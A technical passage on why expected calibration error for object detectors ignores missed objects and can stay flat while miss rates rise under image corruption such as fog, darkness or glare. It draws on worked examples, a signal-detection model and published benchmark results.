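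$$\text{miss rate}=1-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\qquad\qquad \mathrm{ECE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{i\in B_m}(z_i-s_i)\Bigr|$$

The second formula is the earlier definition with the bin sizes multiplied out. A bin's size times its precision is its number of correct detections, and its size times its mean confidence is the sum of its confidence scores. The miss rate divides by the number of objects, while ECE divides by the number of detections. An object with no box adds 1 to $G$, which does not appear in the formula for ECE.

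Suppose a detector finds 740 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the annotators then discover another 1,000 in the same images, none of whom has a predicted box. The miss rate rises from 26% to 63%, but ECE does not change.

Other versions of calibration error also leave out missed objects. *Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023) gives a definition that covers most of them, in which a detection's correctness can be either all or nothing or a degree of overlap with the real object. It also replaces the bins with a smooth weighting that gives more weight to detections with similar scores. The estimate is still an average over detections, so neither finer bins nor partial credit for overlap would include the missed objects. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues point out that a statistical guarantee about the boxes of matched objects does not cover objects the detector never found.

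The detector may have drawn a box around an object that is missed at the operating threshold. For example, it may have given a pedestrian's box a score of 0.10, and the system then discarded the box. If the evaluator computes ECE over the raw output, that box counts, but only as one more detection. If one in ten boxes scored 0.10 is correct, those boxes are perfectly calibrated, even though the system discards them and misses every pedestrian they cover.

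Because ECE divides by $n$, adding useless detections can lower it. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania) shows this by adding one-pixel dummy boxes with a score of 0 to the output of a Faster R-CNN on COCO. These boxes are never correct, so a score of 0 has no calibration error. The paper reports LaECE, which for 2D images compares the score with precision times the average IoU of the correct boxes. Filling each image up to 100 detections cut LaECE from 15.1% to 3.9%, and filling it up to 500 cut it to 0.9%. AP stayed at 39.9 throughout, and the detector found the same objects.

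### Losing detections at a constant ECE

Suppose a corruption removes a share $\delta$ of the detections in every bin. It takes the same share of the right ones and the wrong ones, and it leaves the average score in the bin as it was. Each bin's sum then shrinks by the factor $1-\delta$, and so does $n$, so the factor cancels and ECE stays the same. The number of correct detections shrinks by the same factor, but the number of real objects does not:

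$$\text{new miss rate}=1-(1-\delta)(1-\text{old miss rate})$$

As $\delta$ approaches 1, the miss rate approaches 100% without any change in ECE. (The proof assumes that no duplicate box takes over when a correct one disappears.)

Take a test set with 1,000 objects and a detector whose scores fall into three groups:

| Confidence score | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 detections, precision 0.92 | 150 detections, precision 0.90 |
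| 0.75 | 200 detections, precision 0.70 | 150 detections, precision 0.68 |
| 0.55 | 100 detections, precision 0.48 | 150 detections, precision 0.46 |
| Correct detections | 740 | 306 |
| Miss rate | 26% | 69.4% |
| ECE | 0.039 | 0.070 |

On clean images, the gaps between score and precision are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. Their average, weighted by the number of detections, is 35/900, or 0.039. If a corruption halved the numbers of correct and incorrect detections in every bin, 370 correct detections would remain. The miss rate would be 63%, and ECE would still be 0.039.

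The corruption in the right-hand column is less tidy. It removes most of the confident detections, adds some at 0.55, and lowers precision by two points in every bin. ECE rises by about three percentage points and the miss rate by more than 43. To see where the 43 points come from, write the miss rate in terms of overall precision:

$$\text{miss rate}=1-\frac{n}{G}\times\text{precision}$$

Halving the number of detections from 900 to 450 accounts for 37 of the points. The other 6.4 come from overall precision, which falls from 0.82 to 0.68. ECE responds only to the change in precision. If each bin kept the gap it had on clean images, the new, even mix of scores would give an ECE of 0.050. Each bin is also two points more overconfident, which raises ECE to 0.070.

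Calibration error and miss rate are related, since a drop in precision can affect both. But if the mix of scores and the precision in each bin stay the same, the number of detections affects only the miss rate.

### Changing the scores at a constant LAMR

D-ECE can also change while LAMR stays the same, as when halving every score raised D-ECE in the earlier example. Replacing each score $s$ with $g(s)$ leaves LAMR unchanged for any strictly increasing function $g$. A threshold $c$ on the old scores keeps exactly the same detections as a threshold $g(c)$ on the new ones. Matching also stays the same, because it depends only on which of two boxes scores higher, and $g$ preserves that order. The possible combinations of miss rate and false positives per image are therefore the same as before.

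LAMR uses nine of these combinations, one for each of its fixed values of FPPI. Rescaling changes the numerical values of the nine thresholds but not the sets of detections they keep, so the miss rates and their geometric mean stay the same.

ECE compares scores directly with precision, so mapping each score to its group's precision can reduce ECE to 0. Suppose every detection in the clean example has the score of its group. Mapping 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 to 0.92, 0.70 and 0.48 then lowers ECE from 0.039 to 0, while LAMR stays the same.

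The proof covers LAMR, whose thresholds move with the scores, but not a fixed operating threshold. If the operator applies the perfect recalibration but still keeps only detections scoring 0.5 or higher, the third group's score drops to 0.48 and the system discards those detections. The miss rate rises from 26% to 30.8%, even though the remaining scores are perfectly calibrated. The operator can avoid this by lowering the threshold to 0.48 or by applying the old threshold before recalibrating.

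Oksuz and colleagues first discarded low-scoring detections, then adjusted the scores of the rest with a linear function. For a Faster R-CNN on driving images, this cut LaECE from 26.5% to 9.8%. Their accuracy measure, which combines misses, false detections and badly placed boxes, stayed at 73.5%.

LAMR leaves out some missed pedestrians too. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) shows that the "reasonable" subset can exclude a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car, because it selects people only by the height and visible share of their boxes. The paper uses pixel-by-pixel annotations to sort the pedestrians into new groups and computes the miss rate for each group separately. The foreground group contains clearly visible people at least 190 pixels tall, which in Cityscapes corresponds to a distance of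 about 22 metres, the distance an emergency braking system needs at 30 km/h. The miss rate therefore also depends on which objects an evaluator chooses to count, but the evaluator can correct that choice, whereas ECE excludes missed objects regardless of which objects are chosen.

### Evidence that shift mainly adds misses

The proofs show that misses can rise while ECE stays level, but not how often this happens with real detectors. The best evidence on that comes from Oksuz and colleagues, because they froze the operating thresholds and measured calibration on the detections that a deployed system would keep.

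Taylor and colleagues trained detectors on nuImages, a set of driving photographs, and tested them on BDD45K, 45,000 images from BDD100K taken in different cities, with different cameras, and in more varied weather and light. For each class, they chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on nuImages. A threshold chosen this way normally gives similar rates of missed objects and wrong boxes. On BDD45K, however, their version of Faster R-CNN missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of the boxes it kept were wrong. They conclude from this imbalance that shift hurts a detector at the chosen threshold mainly by making it miss objects.

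That conclusion needs some care because there are no equivalent rates on nuImages itself to compare these two with. The matching rule was also very lenient, counting a box as correct with an IoU as low as 0.10, which makes both error rates lower than the usual threshold of 0.5 would.

Corrupted versions of the same test images allow a more direct comparison. Oksuz and colleagues applied a randomly chosen corruption to each image at severities 1, 3 and 5. They used images from BDD45K and from a general test, in which detectors trained on COCO had to find everyday objects in 45,000 photographs from Objects365. The table shows each rate before and after corruption, in percent.

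| Detector and test | Kept boxes that are wrong | Objects missed | LaECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, driving | 13.2 to 12.2 | 58.1 to 74.7 | 9.5 to 7.2 |
| ATSS, driving | 14.2 to 14.3 | 55.7 to 72.5 | 8.8 to 6.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, general | 48.5 to 52.2 | 52.3 to 72.4 | 17.3 to 18.1 |
| Rank & Sort R-CNN, general | 47.8 to 50.8 | 51.9 to 72.1 | 17.1 to 17.8 |
| ATSS, general | 47.8 to 53.2 | 52.8 to 71.1 | 16.6 to 18.2 |
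| Deformable DETR, general | 45.1 to 49.6 | 50.7 to 69.4 | 16.4 to 17.9 |

The miss rate rose by 17 to 20 points in every row. The share of wrong boxes changed by between −1 and +5 points, and LaECE changed by at most about two points. In the driving test, calibration improved slightly while the detectors missed another sixth of all objects. The six rows include one-stage, two-stage and transformer designs, so the pattern doesn't depend on a single architecture.

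Oksuz and colleagues had recalibrated these detectors' scores, so an ordinary detector would start from a larger calibration error. Unlike ordinary detectors, these could also reject a whole image as too unfamiliar. A rejected image yields no detections, so some of the misses come from rejection rather than from the threshold. At severity 5 a rejection carried no penalty, so the figures for corrupted images probably leave out some of the worst ones.

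The choice of threshold also contributes to the misses. Oksuz and colleagues found that the best thresholds for BDD45K differed from those for nuImages, especially for bicycles. Lowering the threshold can recover an object that the detector reports with a low score, but it also produces more false alarms. Under strong degradation, the detector may not report the object even with a low score.

### When no detections remain

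*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, on finding missing people in drone photographs. The photographs came from two datasets collected in clear daylight. HERIDAL shows wilderness from high altitude, and SARD shows actors playing injured or lost people from lower down. The study applied nine synthetic corruptions, each at three levels, to imitate floods, wildfires, storms and the dust after an earthquake. It chose one threshold per detector on clean validation images and kept it for every corruption, as a search team would have to.

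Their low-light corruption reduces the light, adds the noise cameras produce in dim conditions, and shifts the colours towards blue. The mildest level keeps a third of the light and the strongest keeps 4.5%, which they describe as dim dusk rather than darkness. On clean images, the detectors found 75% to 79% of the people in HERIDAL and 88% to 89% in SARD. At the strongest level, none of the three found anyone in either dataset.

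A threshold that is too strict could produce the same zero if the correct boxes scored just below it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore also computed mAP50, which uses all thresholds, and at the strongest level it was never above 0.010. They conclude that the detections are absent, not just below the threshold. A near-zero mAP50 could also mean that a few correct boxes rank below many false ones, but those would be of little use to a search team either. On night images in BDD100K, by contrast, Taylor and colleagues could bring the misses back within their limit by lowering the threshold, so the detector was still producing correct boxes below the original threshold.

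Some information about the people remains in the dark images. At the mildest level of darkening on HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN still found 45% of the people, while RT-DETR found none in the same images. After Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained the SARD detectors further on images darkened at the two milder levels, the detectors found 6% to 19% of the people at the strongest level.

YOLOv11 found 2 of the 759 people in 300 real night images from VisDrone, another drone dataset, and 4 after the extra training. These images show lit city streets rather than open country, and without daytime images of the same places, it is unclear how much of the failure is due to darkness. The result fits the synthetic one but doesn't confirm it independently.

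YOLOv11 mostly placed its boxes well on the people it still found in the corrupted SARD images. For people it found in both the clean and corrupted images, the two boxes had an average IoU of at least 0.78 under every corruption. In low light, the number of people found in both fell from 202 to 8 to 0 as the light decreased. An operator who checked only the remaining boxes would therefore see few obvious mistakes, although one corruption, glare off water, also added many false alarms.

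Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not measure ECE, and it would mean little in the darkest images. If the system keeps no detections, $n$ is 0 and ECE is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. An evaluation program that returns 0 for an empty sum would then report perfect calibration, even though the detector missed 100% of the people.

A single false box would instead raise ECE almost to its maximum of 1. The operating threshold for Faster R-CNN on HERIDAL was 0.99. If the only detection left is a rock with a score of 0.99, precision is 0 and ECE is 0.99, while the miss rate is still 100%.

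With only a few detections, ECE is defined but mostly reflects chance. If a perfectly calibrated detector produced eight detections, each with a score of 0.8, its measured ECE would average about 0.12. It could never be 0, because that would require exactly 6.4 correct detections. An ECE for heavily degraded images should therefore be reported with the number of detections.

### Measures that count missed objects

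Missed objects can be included in the calibration error by treating each one as a prediction of "background" with probability 1, as Huseljic and colleagues do. In the three-bin example, using a plain average of the gaps, this would raise the calibration error from 0.039 to 0.25 on clean images and from 0.070 to 0.63 on corrupted ones, close to the miss rates of 26% and 69.4%. The probability of 1 also comes from the evaluator, since drawing no box around a pedestrian is not the same as predicting with certainty that the street is empty.

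Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, propose a measure that starts from the objects. Detection transformers such as DETR produce hundreds of predictions per image, far more than there are objects. Park and colleagues argue that training leads such a detector to give each object one prediction with a meaningful score and to push the scores of the other predictions towards zero, even when their boxes are accurate. Users can't be certain which predictions are meaningful, so they have to select some, usually with a threshold, and need a way to judge the selection.

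The standard measures don't help in choosing how many predictions to keep, because keeping every prediction maximises AP, while discarding nearly all of them can lower ECE. If the detector in the example kept only its 600 most confident detections, ECE would improve from 0.039 to 0.030, but the miss rate would rise from 26% to 44.8%. Oksuz and colleagues found a stronger case on COCO, where raising the ATSS detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cut its LaECE from 26.6% to 12.3% but left only 0.3 detections per image, compared with an average of 7.3 objects.

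The object-level calibration error (OCE) of Park and colleagues averages over real objects instead. Each object gets a Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, and an object that no prediction covers gets the maximum penalty. With a single class and one detection per object, this reduces to

$$\mathrm{OCE}=\frac{1}{G}\Bigl(\text{number of missed objects}+\sum_{\text{found objects}}(1-s)^2\Bigr)$$

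The next table applies this simplified version to the three-bin example and to some variations on it.

| Case | Miss rate | ECE | Simplified OCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 26% | 0.039 | 0.280 |
| Clean, scores perfectly recalibrated | 26% | 0 | 0.289 |
| Clean, every score raised to 1 | 26% | 0.178 | 0.260 |
| Half of each clean bin removed | 63% | 0.039 | 0.640 |
| Corrupted images | 69.4% | 0.070 | 0.715 |

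Unlike ECE, which leaves out missed objects, OCE does reflect the missing half of the detections. But as a measure of calibration, it ranks the first three rows in the wrong order. Perfect recalibration makes OCE slightly worse, and raising every score to 1 improves it, even though the detector is then badly overconfident. This version of OCE averages only over real objects, so it leaves out boxes that match none of them and does not penalize high scores for false detections.

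Park and colleagues call a prediction calibrated if its class probabilities match the true ones for a given object, which differs from the sense used in ECE. If an object in the fog is equally likely to be a cyclist or a pedestrian, the prediction should give each a probability of one half. The Brier score rewards this, so with several classes OCE retains some information about calibration. But the operator of the lamp-post camera can't use OCE to find out how often a box with a score of 0.8 contains a pedestrian, because the answer depends on the boxes that contain nobody. OCE is better suited to choosing which predictions to keep, which is why Park and colleagues designed it.

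Oksuz and colleagues count misses without putting them into the calibration error. Their accuracy measure, the localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error, is

$$\mathrm{LRP}=\frac{N_{FP}+N_{FN}+\sum_{TP}(1-q)}{N_{FP}+N_{FN}+N_{TP}}$$

where the $N$s are the numbers of false positives, misses and true positives, and $q$ rises from 0 to 1 as a correct box fits its object better. The scores don't appear in it, except through the threshold. They then take the harmonic mean of $1-\mathrm{LRP}$ and $1-\mathrm{LaECE}$, which is low if either part is poor. For Faster R-CNN on the driving images, corruption lowered this combined score from 41.5% to 28.8%. LaECE had improved from 9.5% to 7.2%, so the whole decline came from the LRP error, which rose from 73.1% to 83.0%.

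## How corruption changes the scores of the detections that remain

Corruption can also lower the score of a pedestrian's box below the operating threshold. The scores of the boxes that stay above it may or may not remain close to their precision, depending largely on whether the corruption hides real objects or creates things that look like them.

Signal detection theory, which studies how an observer separates a weak signal from noise, offers a simple model of both cases. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

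### When real objects fade

Suppose the detector looks at candidate patches of an image and measures some evidence $z$ for each one. For background patches, $z$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For patches that contain an object, the mean is 4 and the variance is also 1. There are ten background patches for every object. If the scores are perfectly calibrated on clean images, each score must equal the share of patches with that much evidence that really contain an object:

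$$s(z)=\frac{\varphi(z-4)}{\varphi(z-4)+10\,\varphi(z)}=\frac{1}{1+10\,e^{\,8-4z}}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. At an operating threshold of 0.5, the system keeps every patch with $z$ above 2.58. It misses 7.7% of the objects and reports one false box for every 20 objects. Precision is 0.949, and ECE is 0.

Suppose a corruption lowers the object mean from 4 to 2 and leaves the background unchanged, while the detector still computes scores with the old formula. The median object's score falls from 0.997 to 0.09, and the miss rate rises to 71.8%. The table gives results for this and other object means, calculated by integrating the model numerically, with ECE computed over kept detections in very narrow bins.

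| Object mean | Miss rate | Precision | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (clean) | 7.7% | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0 |
| 3 | 33.6% | 0.930 | 0.888 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 71.8% | 0.850 | 0.817 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 94.2% | 0.535 | 0.753 | 0.218 |
| 0 | 99.5% | 0.091 | 0.729 | 0.638 |

When the object mean falls from 4 to 2, the miss rate rises by 64 percentage points and ECE by only 6. ECE rises steeply only in the last two rows. The number of false boxes never changes in this model, so they make up a large part of the remaining detections once nearly all the objects have dropped below the threshold. By that point, the detector has missed more than nine objects in ten.

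Even at an object mean of 2, the scores are wrong. Among patches with evidence $z$, the share that contain an object is now $1/(1+10\,e^{\,2-2z})$, which equals the old score only at $z=3$, where both are 0.845. Below $z=3$ the scores are too low, because moderate evidence is now typical of a real object. A box with a score of 0.5 is correct 70% of the time. Above $z=3$ the scores are too high, because fewer objects now reach such strong evidence while the background reaches it as often as before. At $z=3.5$ the score is 0.976, but only 94% of the boxes are correct.

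About half of the kept detections have $z$ below 3, with a mean score of 0.68 and a precision of 0.77. The rest have a mean score of 0.95 and a precision of 0.92. Overall, the kept detections are slightly underconfident.

The operator could recover the missed objects by lowering the threshold, but getting back to a miss rate of 7.7% would require keeping every box that scores above 0.0003, which would bring in about 2.8 false boxes per object. Recalibration would not restore the lost evidence. Taylor and colleagues cite a test on Foggy Cityscapes that is consistent with this. Isotonic regression, a recalibration method that fits a non-decreasing function to the scores, improved calibration in that test, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

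### Evidence that scores fade

Haze is the easiest corruption to connect to the model. The smoke and dust in AegisBench follow a standard formula for light passing through haze:

$$I = Jt + A(1-t)$$

$J$ is the original image, $A$ is the colour of the haze and $t$ is the share of light that gets through. Haze multiplies the brightness difference between a pedestrian and the wall behind them by $t$, so the contrast halves when half the light gets through. If the evidence were proportional to contrast and nothing else changed, the object mean would then fall from 4 to 2.

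Fog had a similar effect on a drone detector. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten levels of synthetic fog to clear video frames and tested a YOLOv5m model trained only on clear ones. By the third level, recall had fallen from 0.919 to 0.382. From about the fifth level on, none of the correct detections had a high score. In one example, the detector found the drone with falling confidence at the two lightest levels, then missed it although it was still in the picture.

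The boxes that remained were still well placed, with a mean IoU of about 0.75 at every fog level. Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that fog reduces contrast until detection scores drop below the threshold. Their fog was thickest at the centre of the image, where most of the drones were. When they spread the fog evenly, accuracy declined less but in the same pattern.

The share of false boxes among the detections also rose with the fog, but this share can rise without any new false boxes. In the model, it triples from 5% to 15% when the object mean falls to 2, while the number of false boxes stays the same. Another fog study, *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), found that missed targets were the main failure and that false alarms with high scores remained rare. Precision therefore held up better than recall, although it could shift noticeably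 once few detections were left.

Training on foggy frames changes the scores. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained a second model on equal numbers of clear and foggy frames, and its correct detections kept a typical score of about 0.8 at every fog level. At the fifth level, its AP50 was 0.829, compared with 0.229 for the model trained on clear frames. The second model still lost most of its accuracy in the thickest fog, so training on fog can help a model use weak evidence only if the image still contains some.

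A detector can miss a person because it gives the correct box a low score or because it produces no correct box, and the AegisBench results partly separate these two causes. AP counts precision as zero at any recall the detector never reaches, so AP can't be much higher than the share of people who have a correct box at some score, however low. If AP50 is higher than recall at the operating threshold, the difference is a rough lower bound on the share of people whose correct boxes the threshold discarded. The next table applies this to YOLOv11 on the SARD drone photographs, at the strongest level of each corruption. Vinaykumar and Kamasani report the recall and AP50, and the last column is inferred from them.

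| Corruption | Recall at threshold | AP50 | People with a correct box below the threshold, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 0.928 | 4% |
| Rain | 0.855 | 0.920 | 7% |
| Glare off water | 0.666 | 0.686 | 2% |
| Motion blur | 0.478 | 0.629 | 15% |
| Smoke | 0.391 | 0.573 | 18% |
| Muddy water | 0.191 | 0.408 | 22% |
| Firelight | 0.099 | 0.222 | 12% |
| Dust | 0.058 | 0.114 | 6% |
| Low light | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |

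In muddy water, the detector kept boxes for 19% of the people. It also produced correct boxes for at least another 22%, but these scored below the threshold of 0.30. Blur and smoke show the same pattern. The low-light zeros described earlier correspond to the bottom of the model's table, where the detector has difficulty distinguishing objects from background.

A single number for evidence can describe what happened to the scores, but contrast alone does not predict that number. At the strongest level, smoke and dust reduce the contrast of the whole image almost equally, but YOLOv11 found 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% in dust. The two hazes also differ in colour, patchiness and the grain that dust adds, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not separate these effects.

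Real night images give some support too. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m's recall for people fell from 0.55 on clear daytime images to 0.36 on night images from another dataset, while its precision for people barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.74. Combining these figures with the number of people in each test set gives about 0.22 false detections of people per image in both, so the detector missed many more people at night but apparently did not produce more false detections.

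### When the background looks like objects

A corruption can instead leave the objects unchanged and make the background harder to distinguish from them. In the model, this means returning the object mean to 4 and raising the background mean from 0 to 1.5. The miss rate stays at 7.7% because the same objects pass the same threshold. But the system keeps 1.4 false boxes per object instead of 0.05, and precision falls from 0.949 to 0.396. The mean confidence is still 0.865 and every kept score is too high, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.47.

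Fading objects caused many misses but a small expected calibration error (ECE), while a deceptive background causes a large ECE and no extra misses. An operator who watched only the miss rate would not notice that the deceptive background had made most of the boxes wrong.

Glare off water, one of the AegisBench corruptions, adds bright, blurred spots to the image, and detectors evidently mistake some of them for people. At the strongest level on SARD, Faster R-CNN's precision fell from 0.967 to 0.513, and its false boxes rose from 33 to 655. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found no other corruption that added false boxes on this scale.

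They did not report ECE, but their figures are enough to show that it must have been large. The absolute value of a sum is never greater than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{prec}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|\;\ge\;\Bigl|\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr|$$

The right-hand side is the gap between overall precision and overall mean confidence, because weighting the bin averages by bin size gives the averages over all detections. ECE is at least as large as this gap for any choice of bins, and can be larger when some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, as in the three-bin example at the start.

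Faster R-CNN's operating threshold on SARD was 0.96, so the mean confidence of its kept detections was at least 0.96. Their precision was 0.513, so the ECE over kept detections must have been at least 0.96 − 0.513 = 0.447. This bound is inferred from the published precision and threshold, not measured.

The high threshold also sets an upper limit on ECE. With 25 or fewer bins of equal width, all the kept detections fall into the top bin, so ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and precision. Since no score exceeds 1, ECE was at most 0.487 under glare and at most 0.033 on clean images. Glare therefore made the calibration error at least 13 times as large.

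Unlike the deceptive background in the model, glare also hid people. Recall fell from 0.879 to 0.629, so the number of people missed, out of 1,097, rose from about 133 to 407. Yet kept detections rose by about a third, from roughly 1,000 to 1,345. A search team that judged the detector by its number of boxes would have thought it was finding more people.

Scores can also become too high because there are fewer objects, even if objects and background look the same as before. A camera on a quiet street records the same walls and signposts at 3 a.m. as at noon, but hardly any pedestrians. If the model had 100 background patches per object instead of ten, the miss rate would stay at 7.7%, but precision would fall to 0.65 and ECE would rise to 0.23.

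Precision can also fall because the images contain fewer objects, as Mahin and colleagues' results for cars show. Faster R-CNN's precision for cars fell from 0.48 on clear days to 0.18 at night, but the daytime images had about eleven cars each and the night images about four. The precision and recall figures imply that false detections per image rose from about 9.6 to 12.8, while correct detections fell from 9.0 to 2.8, mostly because there were fewer cars to find. Tests that corrupt clean images avoid this problem because the clean and corrupted versions contain the same objects.

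### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Researchers often draw a reliability diagram to see whether scores are too high or too low. It plots the precision of each bin against its mean confidence. A perfectly calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

In the model, a deceptive background pushes the whole curve below the diagonal. Fading objects flatten it instead. With an object mean of 2, the curve lies above the diagonal for scores between 0.5 and 0.845 and below it for higher scores.

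But real detectors are already miscalibrated on clean images. Carnegie Mellon University's *Calibration*, a student project, compared seven detectors on clean COCO images. Apart from Faster R-CNN, which tends to give scores close to 0 or 1, they were overconfident at low scores and underconfident at high ones. This is roughly the opposite of the error that fading objects add in the model, so part of a corruption's effect might cancel an error the detector already had.

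Such a cancellation can occur in the model. Suppose the detector learned its scores from images with one background patch per object and is now used on street images with ten. On clean images, all its kept scores are too high, and ECE is 0.128 with a miss rate of 2.3%. If corruption lowers the object mean from 4 to 3, the miss rate rises to 15.9% but ECE falls to 0.111. Moderate evidence now comes from a real object more often, so the inflated scores are closer to the true probabilities. If the mean falls to 2, half the objects are missed and ECE is 0.147, only slightly worse than on clean images.

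This could help explain why fog halved the D-ECE of Munir and colleagues' Faster R-CNN while its accuracy fell, and why ECE rose at night for some of Cygert and Czyżewski's detectors but not others. However, the improvement in the model is much smaller than the one in fog, and neither study tested this explanation.

Mahin and colleagues' calibration results also differ by detector. Comparing their fog and night images keeps both conditions within one dataset:

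| Detector | mAP50, fog | mAP50, night | ECE, fog | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.688 | 0.317 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.600 | 0.278 | 0.244 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.271 | 0.104 | 0.531 | 0.579 |

All three detectors lost more than half their accuracy between fog and night, while ECE moved by less than 0.05. YOLO11m's very low ECE values may be misleading. Such a detector can produce many boxes with scores near zero, and if these were included, they would lower ECE, as the one-pixel dummy boxes did in Oksuz and colleagues' test.

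DETR's scores at night were probably far too high. Its precision was at most 0.35 for any class, and the gap between precision and confidence in an underconfident bin can't exceed the precision. If ECE was computed on the same boxes as precision, at least 0.23 of the 0.579 ECE must have come from overconfidence.

*Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) found detectors poorly calibrated on both clean and shifted images. A correction that works on clean images may help more or less on corrupted ones. *Cal-DETR* (2023), which adjusts calibration during training, tested its method on COCO images with randomly chosen corruptions. For one transformer detector, Deformable DETR, the method lowered calibration error by 4.4 percentage points on clean images but only 1.9 on corrupted ones. For another, UP-DETR, it lowered the error by 1.6 points on clean images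 and 2.0 on corrupted ones.

Underconfidence can cause a system that filters detections by score to discard correct ones. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* points out that some methods for adapting a detector to new conditions train it on its own confident detections. If correct boxes get low scores in the new conditions, these methods discard them, which lowers recall. An ordinary operating threshold also removes correct boxes with low scores. In the model with an object mean of 2, the system discards a box with a score of 0.4 even though the box is more likely than not to be right.

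### How removing duplicate boxes changes the scores

A network usually draws several overlapping boxes around the same pedestrian. In *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?*, Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2023) attribute this to training, which typically rewards the network for assigning many candidate boxes to each object, because real objects are rare compared with background. Most detectors remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS) before showing the boxes to a user. NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats this with the boxes that remain.

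Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues (2021), in *From Black-box to White-box*, measured calibration before and after non-maximum suppression. They used two detectors trained on COCO and included only detections of people with scores of at least 0.3. For the measurement before suppression, they counted every box that overlapped a person well enough as correct, including duplicates.

Suppression cut Faster R-CNN's boxes from 37,355 to 4,496. With a required IoU of 0.6, the detector's D-ECE rose from 4.6% to 9.4%, and its scores went from fairly well calibrated to clearly overconfident. With a required IoU of 0.5, D-ECE rose only from 6.9% to 7.8%.

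For example, suppose eight boxes cover a pedestrian and two cover a signpost that looks like one, all with a score of 0.8. Eight of the ten boxes are correct, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppression leaves one box on each object, still with a score of 0.8. Precision is now 0.5, so the detector is overconfident by 0.3. When the scores differ, suppression keeps the highest one in each cluster, which also raises the mean confidence.

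RetinaNet, which is trained with focal loss, behaved differently. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already gets right and so leads to lower scores. Before suppression, RetinaNet was underconfident, with a D-ECE of 23.1% at the same IoU of 0.6. After suppression, the D-ECE was 20.9%, with scores below 0.5 now too high and scores above 0.5 still too low.

When Schwaiger and colleagues recalibrated the scores of the raw boxes and then applied suppression, both detectors became overconfident again. Recalibrating after suppression works much better, at least on clean images. Gilg and colleagues reduced the post-suppression ECE of a Faster R-CNN from 7.8% to 0.2% by recalibrating the remaining boxes, and the detector's mAP stayed the same.

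Gilg and colleagues also tried leaving out suppression. Their method lowers a box's score according to how much it overlaps a higher-scoring box, using a function fitted to labelled images. It counts duplicates as wrong, so a likely duplicate gets a score near zero and does little harm. With this method, the same Faster R-CNN had an ECE of 0.03% and an mAP of 41.4, slightly higher than the 40.8 with standard suppression. They warn that the scores can become too high or too low if the method is used on images that differ from those used for fitting.

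Corruption can cause this by changing how many boxes the detector places on an object. If fog reduced the pedestrian's eight boxes to two in the example above, and the scores stayed at 0.8, precision before suppression would drop from 0.8 to 0.5. Precision after suppression would not change, because one box would still remain on the pedestrian and one on the signpost. On Huseljic and colleagues' shifted traffic images, calibration instead got worse only for the filtered predictions. In either case, a test on raw boxes can misjudge the calibration of the boxes the lamp-post camera acts on, so the test should use the detections that remain after suppression and the operating threshold.

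## Image classification and segmentation, where every input is scored

An image classifier gives every image a label and a confidence score, so every wrong label counts toward its expected calibration error (ECE). If a detector's ECE changes less than its miss rate mainly because ECE excludes missed objects, a classifier's accuracy and ECE should be more closely linked.

The inequality that gave a lower bound on ECE under glare shows how close that link has to be. For a classifier, it becomes

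$$\bigl|\text{accuracy}-\text{mean confidence}\bigr|\le \mathrm{ECE}$$

A classifier with a mean confidence of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.05 must label between 55% and 65% of the images correctly. For a detector, the same bound applies only to precision, and the miss rate can take any value.

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on clean images, with an accuracy of 0.90, and fog lowers its accuracy to 0.50. If its mean confidence stays at 0.90, its ECE is at least 0.40. ECE can stay at 0 only if mean confidence also falls to 0.50. So accuracy can fall without a rise in ECE only if the scores fall too or were too low to begin with. A detector can also get worse without a rise in ECE if some of its detections disappear.

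### Classifiers under increasing corruption

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made an early large comparison of ordinary networks with several methods that aim to produce better scores. They trained classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then tested them on 16 types of corruption at five intensities, which gives 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The table shows the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE over the 80 versions for three of the methods.

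| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057, 0.127, 0.288 | 0.057, 0.102, 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022, 0.049, 0.180 | 0.031, 0.072, 0.129 |
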